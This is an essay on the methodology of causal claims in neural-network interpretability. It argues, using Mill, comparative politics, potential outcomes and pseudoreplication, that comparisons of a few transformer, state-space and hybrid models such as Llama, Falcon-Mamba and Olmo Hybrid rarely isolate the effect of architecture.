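# Causal claims about neural network mechanisms from comparisons of a few models

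## Models, mechanisms and the comparison of a few cases

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied two language models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, which is a transformer, and Falcon-Mamba-7B, which is a state-space model. They found that a handful of components in each model fetch information from earlier in the text, and that these components focus sharply in Llama and more diffusely in Falcon-Mamba. They also found that state-space models do worse on tasks that depend on such fetching. They concluded that the architecture causes the diffuse focus, which in turn causes much of the worse performance.

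Reasoning of this kind is common in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Researchers examine two or four models, find an internal difference that accompanies a difference in design, and conclude that the design caused it. But Llama and Falcon-Mamba differ in much besides their basic design. Meta trained Llama, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-Mamba on different text. Falcon-Mamba also lacks the blocks, present in every layer of Llama, that process each word separately. Any of these differences, or chance, might have shaped the components in question. Bick and colleagues supplemented the comparison by disabling components and moving them between models, but many conclusions about architecture have little more than a comparison to support them.

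### Models and where they come from

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose results depend on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The "8B" in Llama's name means that it has about eight billion parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers.

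The network's architecture specifies which operations it contains, their order and their size. It limits what the network can compute but does not set the weights. During training, a program feeds the network text, compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The text is called the training data. One execution of this process is a training run, and it produces one model.

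Each training run starts from random weights and uses the data in a random order, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. Two runs with the same architecture and data but different seeds produce different models, so van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) warn in *PolyPythias* that conclusions from single runs may mislead. A checkpoint is a snapshot of the weights at one moment in a run. The original release of Pythia, a widely used family of open models, has 154 checkpoints for each model size, from the untrained network to the final step. The checkpoints for each size all come from one run with one seed, so they show how that model developed but not how a model trained with a different seed would have developed.

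In a transformer, attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights that sum to one across that token and all earlier ones, then passes on a mixture of their contents in those proportions. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and researchers refer to heads by position, so L16H22 is head 22 in layer 16. Because a head can draw on any earlier token, the model has to keep a record of all of them, and this record grows with the text.

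A state-space model keeps no such record. It carries a state, a block of numbers of fixed size, and revises it at every token. For Mamba, a leading family of these models, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, write the revision as

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the old state and $x_t$ is the representation of the current token. $\bar{A}_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, and $\bar{B}_t$ sets how much of the token enters the new state. Both depend on a gate, a number that the network computes from the token. A high gate value replaces nearly all of the old state with the new token, and a low one leaves the state almost unchanged. The recurrence is not attention in the strict sense, but it can be rewritten as a table of weights between tokens, which is why Bick and colleagues can speak of heads and attention patterns in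 both kinds of model.

A hybrid model combines attention layers with layers that carry a fixed-size state, partly to save memory. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that, at a length of 32,000 tokens and in the configuration of Olmo 3, an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, a full attention layer stores 512 MiB, while a layer of Gated DeltaNet, a fixed-state design related to Mamba, stores about 1 MiB. Their hybrid has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. Nemotron-H, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 are also hybrids, so the question of how the choice of layer affects a model's internals now applies to widely used models.

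### Ablation and activation patching

A mechanism is the set of parts, with their interactions, that produces a given behaviour in a network. When researchers propose a specific set of components and connections as the mechanism for a task in one model, they call it a circuit. Watching a network's activity shows only what accompanies the behaviour. To find out what produces it, they change something inside and run the network again. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace the popularity of this approach to 2020, when Vig and colleagues began to score neurons and attention heads by their causal importance. The usual measure is a subtraction:

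effect = score with the component's natural activity − score with replacement activity

The input stays the same in both runs. Ablation replaces a component's activity with zero or with its average over many inputs, which removes whatever the component contributed on this particular input. Activation patching replaces it with the component's activity from a run on another input.

Suppose a prompt gives a small dictionary, with entries including "scallops: 84" and "present: 50", and then asks for the value of "scallops". Bick and colleagues use prompts like this, but the probabilities here are invented. The model gives 84 a probability of 0.90. Setting one head's output to zero lowers this to 0.30, an effect of 0.60, so the head matters to the answer, but it is still unclear what the head contributes. To find out, the researcher runs the model on the same dictionary with a question about "present",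 records the head's activity, and inserts it into the run about "scallops". If the probability of 84 then falls to 0.10 and that of 50 rises to 0.80, the head carries information about which entry to fetch. If the probability of 84 instead stays at 0.90, the head is doing something common to both questions, such as handling the format of the list.

Real effects can be just as large. Bick and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first 18 layers and left a single attention head in each of the last two. This pruned model still scored 66.32% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test answered with the letter A, B, C or D. When they also removed the head L16H22, the score fell to 24.36%, about what guessing gives, while the average on a group of tests of factual and common-sense knowledge stayed at 39%. Pruning exaggerates the head's importance because it leaves almost nothing else that could do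 the same work. In the complete model, removing L16H22 lowered accuracy on a task using dictionaries with 20 entries from 85.6% to 76%. The tasks differ, so the two drops are not strictly comparable, but a reader who saw only the MMLU result would think the whole model depended on a single head.

Yarden and colleagues give a clear example of activation patching. They gave two Mamba models a phone book and asked for one person's number, stating the name before the list. A second version of the prompt had a marker word in front of the right entry, which more than doubled one model's accuracy on long lists. They then copied the gate values for the roughly ten tokens of the phone number from the marked version into the unmarked one. This raised accuracy nearly to the marked level, and copying in the other direction lowered it to the unmarked level. An intervention that works in both directions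 is stronger evidence than a simple ablation, because damaging a network can lower a score for many reasons but will rarely raise it.

### Why there are few models to compare

An obvious way to reduce the uncertainty in the opening comparison would be to train many transformers and many state-space models and examine the internals of each. This is feasible for small models. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) lists 320 GPU-hours for a model with 14 million parameters and 5,700 for one with a billion, where a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one processor, here an Nvidia A100. Training a model with 410 million parameters takes about a week on sixteen A100s.

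Training costs rise quickly from there. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that pretraining, the long first stage on general text, took about 1.05 million GPU-hours on a newer, faster chip for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model, using 1,024 of these chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The research group Epoch AI gives a median estimate of $490 million for Grok 4, a commercial model from xAI. A developer has little reason to spend that much again to train the same model with a different seed.

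Researchers repeat training runs less often for larger models because each run costs more. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine training runs to the existing run for each of five Pythia sizes, but stopped at 410 million parameters because they could not afford to go larger. They know of one larger effort, ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model by Madaan and colleagues, but its intermediate checkpoints are not public. In November 2026, *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) described repetition with independent seeds as uncommon in pretraining comparisons of this size, and cited two sets of comparisons, at 1 to 8 billion parameters, with a single run per method. Its own main experiments, at up to 3.1 billion parameters, mostly use three seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) uses single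 runs for its main results and adds two seeds for the configuration that matters most to its conclusions. In that configuration, the large gains held up in all three runs, but a small effect on a grammar test changed sign between seeds.

Researchers studying the internals of large models therefore have to use the models that already exist, usually two to five in all, with one training run per design. Bick and colleagues mainly examined four. Researchers can train many more small models, but studying those may answer a different question. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models on artificial lookup tasks and found that transformers and most of the state-space models solved them by different mechanisms. Bick and colleagues studied large pretrained models on ordinary benchmarks and found the same mechanism in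 both kinds of model. They attribute the disagreement to the differences in scale and task, which is plausible, but neither study tests that explanation.

### The same problem with countries

Social scientists have been arguing about comparisons of a few cases for much longer. Anyone studying why some countries have revolutions or grow rich has few countries to compare, and those countries differ in nearly everything. Most of the argument starts from John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843), which set out methods for finding causes by comparing instances that share an outcome or differ in it.

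Mill did not think that these methods worked for social questions. In Book VI of *A System of Logic*, he takes the example of whether protective tariffs make a nation rich. A conclusive comparison would need two nations alike in every respect except their tariffs, and Mill calls the idea that anyone could find such a pair "manifestly absurd". A nation's tariffs result from its position, interests and opinions, so two nations alike in everything else would have the same tariffs too. Experiment can't settle the question either, because no investigator can impose a tariff on a country to see what happens. Finding several rich nations that all have tariffs proves almost nothing, because prosperity has many causes.

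Kurzman (2025), in *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science*, describes a widespread belief that Mill had endorsed his methods for social research. Mill had explicitly rejected them for that purpose, preferring to reason from general principles and check the results against history. The methods still rose to prominence in comparative politics and sociology in the 1970s. Adam Przeworski and Henry Teune recommended comparing countries that differ in most respects but share an outcome, while Arend Lijphart preferred countries as alike as possible. Lijphart acknowledged that the approach had too many variables and too few cases, and advised researchers to use statistics or experiments where they could. By the 1990s the critics were winning the debate. Stanley Lieberson, for one, objected that the methods could not handle causes that only raise the probability of an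 effect, or causes that work in combination.

Part of the response was to stop treating a country as a single data point. In process tracing, a term that Alexander George did much to popularise, the researcher reconstructs the sequence of events inside one case and asks whether each step led to the next. The explanation in William Sewell's study of the storming of the Bastille, for example, depends on the order of events. The French National Assembly first took the news as a disaster, and came to treat the attack as a legitimate act of the people only after the king had pulled back his troops. A table that recorded only whether each country had a riot, a retreating king and a revolution would leave out that order.

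### What carries over to neural networks

Comparisons of neural networks, like comparisons of nations, involve few cases that differ in many ways. Mill's deeper objection also applies, because architectural features tend to bring other changes with them. Merrill and colleagues tried to match Olmo Hybrid closely to the existing 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Gated DeltaNet layers need more parameters than the attention layers they replace, so the team cut the number of heads from 32 to 30 and changed their dimensions, but the hybrid still had 7.0 billion parameters to Olmo 3's 6.8 billion. They also doubled the batch size in a later stage of training, for reasons unrelated to the architecture. The two models are matched far more closely than any two nations could be, but they still differ in more than one respect.

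The biggest difference is that researchers can copy, alter and rerun a network, while historians cannot rerun 1789 with the troops still in Paris. Yarden and colleagues, for example, reran a network on the same phone book and changed only the gates for about ten tokens. Researchers can also transplant parts from one network to another. Bick and colleagues built a state-space imitation of Llama by training each layer separately to reproduce the output of the corresponding Llama layer, and the result scored 33% on MMLU. They then put the original layers back one at a time. Most of these swaps had little effect or lowered the score, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50%. A network's history is also often easier to recover. The makers of Olmo 3, for example, released all of its intermediate checkpoints and its training data.

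Mill's complaint that nobody can run the experiment thus fails for small networks, because a researcher can choose the architecture, hold the data fixed and train as many times as the budget allows. The complaint still applies in large part to models the size of Llama, because training them is expensive. Intervening on a finished model takes far less compute than training one at any scale, but it shows only what a component does in that model. Whether the architecture caused the component to form is a question about training, which work on one model's finished weights cannot settle.

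## Stating the causal claim and counting the cases

The claim "Llama retrieves well because its attention heads focus sharply" could mean that Llama would retrieve worse if a researcher blurred those heads. It could also mean that attention layers lead models to develop sharply focused heads, and that models without attention layers retrieve worse because they lack such heads. A researcher can check only the first interpretation on a finished model.

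Published claims are often ambiguous. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and judged that readers could take about half to assert more than the evidence supports. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than bad experiments, and advise researchers to name the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it. Readers also need to know the assumptions under which a measurement gives that quantity. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), Lin and Liu found no section stating these assumptions in ten hand-picked papers. They also found none in another thirty, but for those they used only titles and abstracts, where such a section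 would be unlikely to appear.

### Four kinds of claim

The comparison of Llama and Falcon-Mamba can supply an example of each kind.

| Kind of claim | Example | What a direct test changes | One case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-model | Head L16H22 helps Llama-3.1-8B look up dictionary entries | The head's activity in that model | One prompt |
| Architecture | State-space layers make retrieval heads less focused | The architecture, before training | One training run |
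| Mediation | State-space layers lower retrieval scores by making the heads less focused | The architecture before training, and the heads' focus separately | One training run |
| Class of models | State-space models in general have less focused retrieval heads than transformers | The architecture, across many designs, sizes and datasets | One combination of design, size and dataset |

A causal claim about a single model does not require a second model, but it should specify the intervention. "Removing L16H22 lowers Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on dictionaries with 20 entries" identifies the component, the change, the task and the model, whereas "L16H22 matters" identifies only the component. Testing more prompts of the same type makes the estimate more precise but does not extend it to other tasks. A successful intervention also does not rule out that other components could do the same work.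 Joshi and colleagues give the example of changing the activity at one layer to make a model refuse harmful requests. If this works, it shows that the change produces refusals on the tested prompts, but not that this is the model's refusal mechanism or that the change will work against new kinds of attack.

An architecture claim is about what training produces. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish a particular trained model from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, the data and the method of setting the initial weights. They trained 25 versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, so that researchers could study the procedure as well as the single model most of them had been using. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, similarly defines a "model instance"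 by its architecture, initial weights and training data. To test an architecture claim directly, a researcher would change the architecture, keep the data the same, and repeat the training from many sets of initial weights. Each training run counts as one case, however many heads or prompts the researcher examines in the resulting model.

Comparisons of released models fall short of such a test by varying amounts. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, sorts them into four grades. In the weakest, the models differ in both software and architecture. In the second, the software, hardware and workload match. In the third, a matched comparison, the models also match in family, size, training and tokenizer. In the fourth, a causal ablation, only the architectural component varies. Verma's own test of processing speed reached the second grade. On the same software, Qwen3-8B processed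 long prompts 2.65 to 5.16 times as fast as the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, but Verma does not attribute the gap to architecture, because the models also differ in generation, training, size and tokenizer. Verma recommends naming such differences in the same sentence as the result, which would improve many interpretability papers too.

Bick and colleagues' main conclusion is a mediation claim: the architecture makes the heads more diffuse, and the diffuse heads lower the scores. Such a claim can be largely wrong even when each step is real. Suppose that state-space layers do make retrieval heads more diffuse, and that diffuse heads lower Falcon-Mamba's accuracy by two points. If the model trails by twenty points, other causes account for the remaining eighteen. To test the claim directly, researchers would train both architectures, set the mechanism in each model to the state it has in the other,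 and measure how much of the gap closes. Each training run would still count as one case, because one of the steps takes place during training.

A claim about a whole class of models covers designs, sizes and datasets that nobody has tried. Ten runs of Pythia-410M are ten cases for a claim about that architecture on that data, but closer to one case for a claim about transformers, because they all share a single design. Nobody has a list of all possible transformers to sample from, and Trott points out that it is unclear what a representative sample of language models would be. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers who have only a few independent models to treat their results as descriptions of those models.

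### Potential outcomes

Statisticians have a notation that makes the difficulty with architecture claims exact. Seawright (2018), in *Beyond Mill*, applies it to comparisons of two countries or two people. Each case has two potential outcomes: $Y(i,T)$ is the outcome if case $i$ receives the treatment, and $Y(i,C)$ is the outcome if it does not. The causal effect in case 1 is the difference between its own two outcomes:

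$$Y(1,T) - Y(1,C)$$

A country either had the tariff or did not, so one of these outcomes never happens. The researcher fills the gap with an untreated second case and computes $Y(1,T) - Y(2,C)$. Adding and subtracting $Y(1,C)$ shows what this contains:

$$Y(1,T) - Y(2,C) = [Y(1,T) - Y(1,C)] + [Y(1,C) - Y(2,C)]$$

The first bracket is the causal effect in case 1. The second is the difference there would have been between the cases if neither had been treated. The comparison therefore equals the causal effect only if $Y(2,C) = Y(1,C)$.

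Suppose the treatment is using state-space layers in place of attention, and the outcome is accuracy on a retrieval test. A state-space model scores 60%, and the same developer, with the same data, would have got 75% from a transformer, so the effect is −15 points. If the researcher instead compares the state-space model with another developer's transformer, which scores 82% because of better data, the difference is −22 points. The researcher can't tell from the two scores that 7 of those points come from the data rather than the architecture. For Falcon-Mamba and Llama, Seawright's condition means that a transformer trained with Falcon-Mamba's methods and data would have scored the same as Llama. Seawright notes that this is stricter than any widely used statistical method requires. For example, regression can handle random measurement error, but a comparison of two cases can't.

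Within one trained model, the difficulty mostly disappears. The researcher can run Llama on a prompt with L16H22 intact, then on the same prompt with the head removed, and so observe both potential outcomes of a single case. Lin and Liu list two assumptions that usually accompany this notation. The first is that treating one case does not affect the outcome of another, which holds here because the weights stay the same from prompt to prompt. The second is that the choice of which cases to treat is unrelated to their potential outcomes, which holds because every prompt is run both with and without the head. The interpretation remains uncertain. For instance, removing a head may activate a parallel circuit that is normally dormant, in which case the measured effect is correct but understates what the head ordinarily does.

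For training runs, even $Y(1,C)$ needs a careful definition. Two architectures usually have weights of different shapes, so a run cannot restart from the same initial weights with the other architecture. Sellam and colleagues call such comparisons unpaired, and compare the average over many runs of one design with the average over many runs of the other. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that averaging over seeds treats whatever is peculiar to one seed as noise. Averaging therefore suits the question of whether attention layers tend to produce focused retrieval heads, but not the question of why this particular Llama relies so heavily on head 22 of layer 16.

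### Four ways to justify comparing two cases

Seawright considers four reasons why the two untreated outcomes might match and finds all of them implausible for human societies, but some are more plausible for neural networks.

Participants in a randomised experiment differ in many ways, but the differences average out between a large treated group and a large untreated one. This can't happen with only one case on each side. A researcher who trains twenty small models per architecture can rely on averaging to balance random differences in initial weights and data order, but not systematic differences. Twenty Llamas trained on Meta's data and twenty Falcon-Mambas trained on the Technology Innovation Institute's would differ in data just as much as one of each.

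Differences might also cancel within a case. For example, Falcon-Mamba's training text might raise its score by three points while its lack of separate word-processing blocks lowers it by three. Seawright sees no reason to expect differences to cancel rather than add up. To show that they cancel, a researcher would need to know the size of each effect, and could then subtract the effects anyway.

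More often, researchers assume that the remaining differences barely matter. Seawright tests this assumption on two conservative American billionaires, David Koch and John Menard Jr. Koch has been fairly open about his political views, while Menard's are known mainly from journalism and lawsuits. One explanation is that customers could boycott Menard's chain of home-improvement stores, while most of Koch's money comes from businesses that sell to other businesses. But Koch also grew up in a richer family and has different social circles. A reader who thinks social circles matter as much as boycotts has no reason to accept the explanation, so the comparison persuades only people who already believe that the proposed cause outweighs the other differences.

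This circularity is less of a problem for networks, because researchers can often measure how much the other differences matter. For example, they can train small models on each dataset and compare the scores. For a closely matched pair such as Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, the assumption is reasonable if the effect is large. It is risky if the effect is small, because even chance differences can be considerable. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that the benchmark accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly between seeds even when the data order was fixed.

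Finally, there may be no differences at all. Seawright allows that some laboratories come close to this because their chemical samples are interchangeable for the experiment. Two copies of a finished network are even more alike because every weight is identical, so intervening on one copy is a very clean test. But Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that repeating a training run from the same seed produced models whose weak points differed almost as much as those of models from different seeds.

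### Prompts, heads and training runs

A large test set can hide how few cases a comparison has. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes a student who simulates a million data packets crossing a network and reports a tiny margin of error. If all the packets came from one simulation run, the student has "one experimental unit, observed a million times". Similarly, scoring two language models on a million tokens measures those two models very precisely but still provides only one training run per architecture.

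This error is called pseudoreplication. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) defines it as testing for treatment effects when the treatments have no replicates or the replicates are not independent. An ecologist who warms one pond, leaves another alone and measures 500 fish in each has data on 1,000 fish but only one warmed pond. Hurlbert found the error in 27% of 176 ecological studies, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests. Interpretability researchers can make the same error in several ways. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, but they all developed together in one training run, so a test of the effect of using attention greatly overstates the evidence if it treats them as 1,024 independent results. The same applies to the 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model.

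Valid tests exist for some experiments without replicated treatments, as Hurlbert noted in a reply to critics twenty years later. The mistake is to use a measure of error that does not fit the hypothesis. An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can matter.

Suppose a researcher trains one transformer and one state-space model on the same data, then tests each on its own random sample of 10,000 retrieval prompts. The transformer answers 80% correctly and the state-space model 74%. The researcher then removes one head from the transformer and retests it on the same prompts. Its answers change from right to wrong on 1,700 prompts and from wrong to right on 200, so its accuracy falls by 15 percentage points. The 95% interval for this drop, which reflects the uncertainty from sampling prompts, is about 14.2 to 15.8 points. One model is enough to support the within-model claim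 that this head contributes to this transformer's retrieval.

The 6-point gap between the models needs more care. Let $\sigma_p$ be the standard deviation of the score on a single prompt, about 42 points here because each answer counts as either 0 or 100. Let $\sigma_r$ be the standard deviation of accuracy between training runs of the same design. With $m$ runs per architecture and a fresh sample of $n$ prompts for each run, the standard error of the difference between the architectures is

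$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\left(\sigma_r^2 + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{n}\right)}$$

The researcher can leave out $\sigma_r$ if the question is only whether these two models differ, because the models are fixed. The standard error is then 0.59 points and the 95% interval is 4.8 to 7.2, so the transformer is clearly better at this task than the state-space model. The researcher has to include $\sigma_r$ if the question is whether the architectures differ. If $\sigma_r$ is 4 points, slightly below the 4.4 that *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports across three fine-tuning runs, the standard error rises to 5.7 points. The interval then runs from about −5 to 17, so the state-space architecture could be the better one.

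Raising the number of prompts from 10,000 to a million would narrow that interval by only 0.06 points at each end, because $n$ divides only the prompt term. Ten runs per architecture, with the original 10,000 prompts each, would narrow it to between 2.5 and 9.5 if the average gap stayed at 6. These intervals assume that the designs differ only in architecture and chance. If the transformers had better data, neither error term would account for that advantage.

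Even with many runs, a comparison should account for variation both between runs and between test examples. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, using 25 models for each and sentences about 60 occupations. Measured bias was 0.256 under one method and 0.192 under the other. Accounting only for variation between runs gave a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally biased) of 0.005. Accounting only for the choice of occupations gave 0.053, and accounting for both gave 0.132. Ignoring the choice of occupations would therefore have produced a firm result that the data do not support.

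Krishnamachari's remedy is to reduce each independent run to a single number, such as its average accuracy, and calculate the uncertainty from those numbers. The usual estimate of variance divides by the number of runs minus one. With one run per architecture, that is zero, so the comparison contains no information about $\sigma_r$. The researcher has to estimate $\sigma_r$ from other data, such as repeated runs of a smaller model, and argue that the estimate applies to the architectures being compared.

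## Choosing models that differ in one respect

Repeated training runs cannot correct for a systematic difference between models, such as better data, so a researcher must address such differences when choosing the models. The two designs that political scientists debated in the 1970s can guide this choice, with some changes for neural networks.

### Most-similar and most-different systems

Lijphart advised researchers to look for comparable cases. Collier (1993), in *The Comparative Method*, describes these as cases that differ in the variables whose influence the researcher wants to assess but match on many others that are not the study's main interest. Most-similar systems design applies this idea by comparing the outcomes of cases that differ in a suspected cause but agree in as many other relevant respects as possible. A feature that the cases share cannot by itself explain why their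 outcomes differ. If two models learned from the same text, for example, the text alone does not explain why one retrieves better, although it may suit one architecture more than the other. Any other feature in which the models differ remains a possible explanation.

Przeworski and Teune objected that matching leaves too many possible explanations. Even carefully matched countries differ in many ways, and the researcher cannot tell from the comparison which difference explains the outcome. They preferred the most-different systems design, in which the researcher picks cases that share an outcome but differ in most other respects, then looks for what else the cases have in common. A feature that some of these cases lack cannot be necessary for the outcome.

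Bick and colleagues, for example, found that a handful of components handle retrieval in both Llama and Falcon-Mamba. Only Llama has attention layers, so a model does not need them to develop such components. But the finding doesn't show what does produce them, because the two models have much else in common, such as being trained to predict the next token on huge amounts of web text.

Most-similar design suits architecture claims, which are about the difference that a feature makes. Most-different design is better for finding out how widely a mechanism occurs, or for showing that a suspected cause is unnecessary. Researchers can also combine the two. Collier mentions a study of eight Latin American countries that were roughly alike on several broad dimensions. Within that group, the researchers compared pairs of countries that differed markedly. A researcher studying models might collect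 several pairs from different developers, each pair being a transformer and a hybrid that one developer trained in nearly the same way.

The more closely the cases have to match, the fewer of them there are. Lijphart accepted this in 1975 and favoured fewer, better-matched cases. Closely matched models can be extremely scarce. At the scale of billions of parameters, only a few developers have released a transformer and a hybrid that they meant to be comparable.

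### Choosing models by their outcome

Researchers who use most-different design often choose cases that share an outcome. Barbara Geddes warned in 1990 that this can badly distort causal conclusions. Suppose a researcher picks five models that score above 90% on a retrieval test, finds sharply focused heads in all five, and concludes that sharp focus produces good retrieval. Models that retrieve badly may also have sharply focused heads, but the researcher has not looked at any. Selecting models this way can also hide a real effect. A model with diffuse heads gets into the sample only if something else makes up for them, so focus may seem unrelated to the score among models chosen this way.

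One reply is that researchers can find the missing variation within each case. Collier agrees with Lieberson that comparisons across a few cases are a weak basis for causal claims on their own, but points out that many comparative studies also check their conclusions within cases. A historian can compare a country before and after a reform. An interpretability researcher can do better by blurring the focused heads in each of the five models and measuring how far the score falls. That would support a claim about each of the five models individually, but not about architecture or good retrievers in general.

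Choosing models by outcome is also a risk in most-similar design. A researcher who compares attention patterns in twenty pairs of models and writes about the most striking difference will probably report one that is partly due to chance. For a claim about architecture, it is safer to choose the models by their architecture and training before examining their scores or internals.

### Listing the differences

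The procedure for choosing a pair has three steps:

1. List every difference between the candidate models. Besides the suspected cause, this includes the size and number of their parts, the training data, the training settings, any later training stages, and the software used for evaluation.
2. Mark the differences that could affect the outcome. This depends on what the outcome is. A change in how the model represents word order could easily affect retrieval from long texts, while a change of hardware halfway through training probably matters little.
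3. Remove, measure or bound each marked difference. Removing it means using another version of a model or training a new one. Measuring it means estimating its effect from a separate experiment. Bounding it means showing that it is too small to explain the result, came too late, or works in the wrong direction.

If a marked difference resists all of these, it belongs in the conclusion alongside the result, as Verma recommends.

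Two models trained with identical settings can still differ in how well those settings suit them. For example, the best value for the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, depends on the architecture. *ArchSpace* (2026) compares a design based on the hybrid Qwen3.5 with one based on the transformer Olmo 3, and trains both with the learning rate and batch size (the amount of text per training step) selected for Qwen3.5. If the Qwen3.5 design does better, part of its lead could come from this tuning. A researcher can avoid this problem by tuning each design separately, but then the settings will differ.

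### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B are among the best-matched large pairs available. In three quarters of Olmo 3's layers, each token can draw only on a window of 4,096 tokens. The other layers use full attention. Merrill and colleagues replaced the windowed layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent, and kept the full-attention ones. The pair therefore compares recurrence with windowed attention, and it would be a mistake to read it as a test of recurrence against full attention, especially for long texts.

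The models went through three stages of training: pretraining on general text, mid-training on a smaller selection of high-quality text, and an extension stage on long documents. The table lists the differences between the models other than the change of layer type.

| Residual difference | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B | Earliest stage affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads per layer | 32 | 30 | Pretraining |
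| Width (numbers representing each token) | 4,096 | 3,840 | Pretraining |
| Parameters | 6.8 billion | 7.0 billion | Pretraining |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine curve with its second half stretched | Standard cosine curve | Pretraining |
| Pretraining data | Mix for the 7B model | Improved mix from Olmo 3 32B | Pretraining |
| Pretraining tokens | 5.93 trillion | 5.5 trillion | Pretraining |
| Mid-training data | Mix for the 7B model | Same mix with light extra filtering | Mid-training |
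| Mid-training batch size | Original | Doubled | Mid-training |
| Mid-training runs | One | Two, with their weights merged | Mid-training |
| Long-document training | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | Extension |
| Positional encoding after extension | Rescaled (YaRN) | Removed (DroPE) | Extension |

Some of these differences were unavoidable, since the hybrid would have had 7.7 billion parameters at Olmo 3's width. Others were choices, such as using a newer data mix, which probably improved the model but made the comparison harder to interpret.

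### Which results survive

Merrill and colleagues' main finding was that the hybrid needed 49% fewer training tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same accuracy on MMLU, and 35% fewer to reach the same loss on web text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Both results come from pretraining, so nothing in mid-training or later can explain them.

The difference in parameters is small enough to bound. In a formula that the team fitted to smaller runs, the part of the loss that depends on the number of parameters $N$ is roughly

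$$\frac{72}{N^{0.22}}$$

Going from Olmo 3's 6.8 billion parameters to the hybrid's 7.0 billion lowers the estimated loss by about 0.003. The final losses on held-out text were 2.17 for Olmo 3 and 2.14 for the hybrid, so the extra parameters explain about a tenth of the gap. A similar estimate for training tokens suggests that the hybrid's shorter pretraining raised its loss by about 0.002, which offsets most of the benefit of the extra parameters.

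The learning-rate schedules were similar for most of the run, and the remaining difference probably doesn't favour the hybrid. Models usually improve as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. If the hybrid matched Olmo 3's final MMLU accuracy after about half as many tokens, it did so while its learning rate was still near half its peak.

The data mix is a more serious problem. Preliminary experiments with Olmo 3's original mix showed similar trends, but only near the beginning of training. By the end, better data could account for a good part of the 49%. Smaller runs on identical data also favour the hybrid, so the direction of the result is probably right, but the 49% is not a valid estimate of what the architecture alone contributed.

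At the end of pretraining, the hybrid led by 3.4 points on multiple-choice questions in science and technology but trailed by 2.5 on code. After mid-training, it led on all five of the team's main averages, including code, where it led by 0.8 points. The data, the batch size and the number of merged runs all changed in mid-training, so there is no good reason to attribute the reversal on code to the architecture.

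Results from a similar model give some idea of how much the merging could matter. *Olmo 3* reports that merging three mid-training runs of its predecessor, OLMo 2 7B, produced a model that scored 0.3 to 1.3 points higher in mathematics than the separate runs, and 0.3 to 0.6 points higher on the science questions. After mid-training, Olmo Hybrid led Olmo 3 by 1.4 points in mathematics and 3.6 on the science questions. Merging could therefore explain most of the lead in mathematics but very little of the lead in science. It may explain even less, because early tests of merging on Olmo 3 7B did not show the gains seen in the 32-billion-parameter model.

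The largest reported gain is on RULER, a test of retrieval and related tasks in long texts. At about 64,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, a lead of 14.1 points. But the released hybrid, unlike Olmo 3, has no positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position in the text. When Merrill and colleagues tested a version of the hybrid with the same kind of encoding as Olmo 3, it scored 76.9, a lead of 6.0 points.

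The other 8.1 points come from changing the encoding in the hybrid. The team suspects that recurrent layers make it easier to do without positional encoding because they already process tokens in order. Testing this would require making the same change to Olmo 3.

Even the 6-point lead is uncertain, because the hybrid had twice as much training on long documents. *Olmo 3* reports that more of this training raises RULER scores, particularly for longer texts. Similarly, with matching encodings, the hybrid trails the transformer by 3 points at 4,000 tokens but leads at every greater length. Merrill and colleagues also give two different scores for Olmo 3 at the longest length, 70.9 in one table and 67.8 in another. So the comparison supports the claim that this hybrid handles long texts better than this transformer, but does not show how much of the advantage comes from recurrence.

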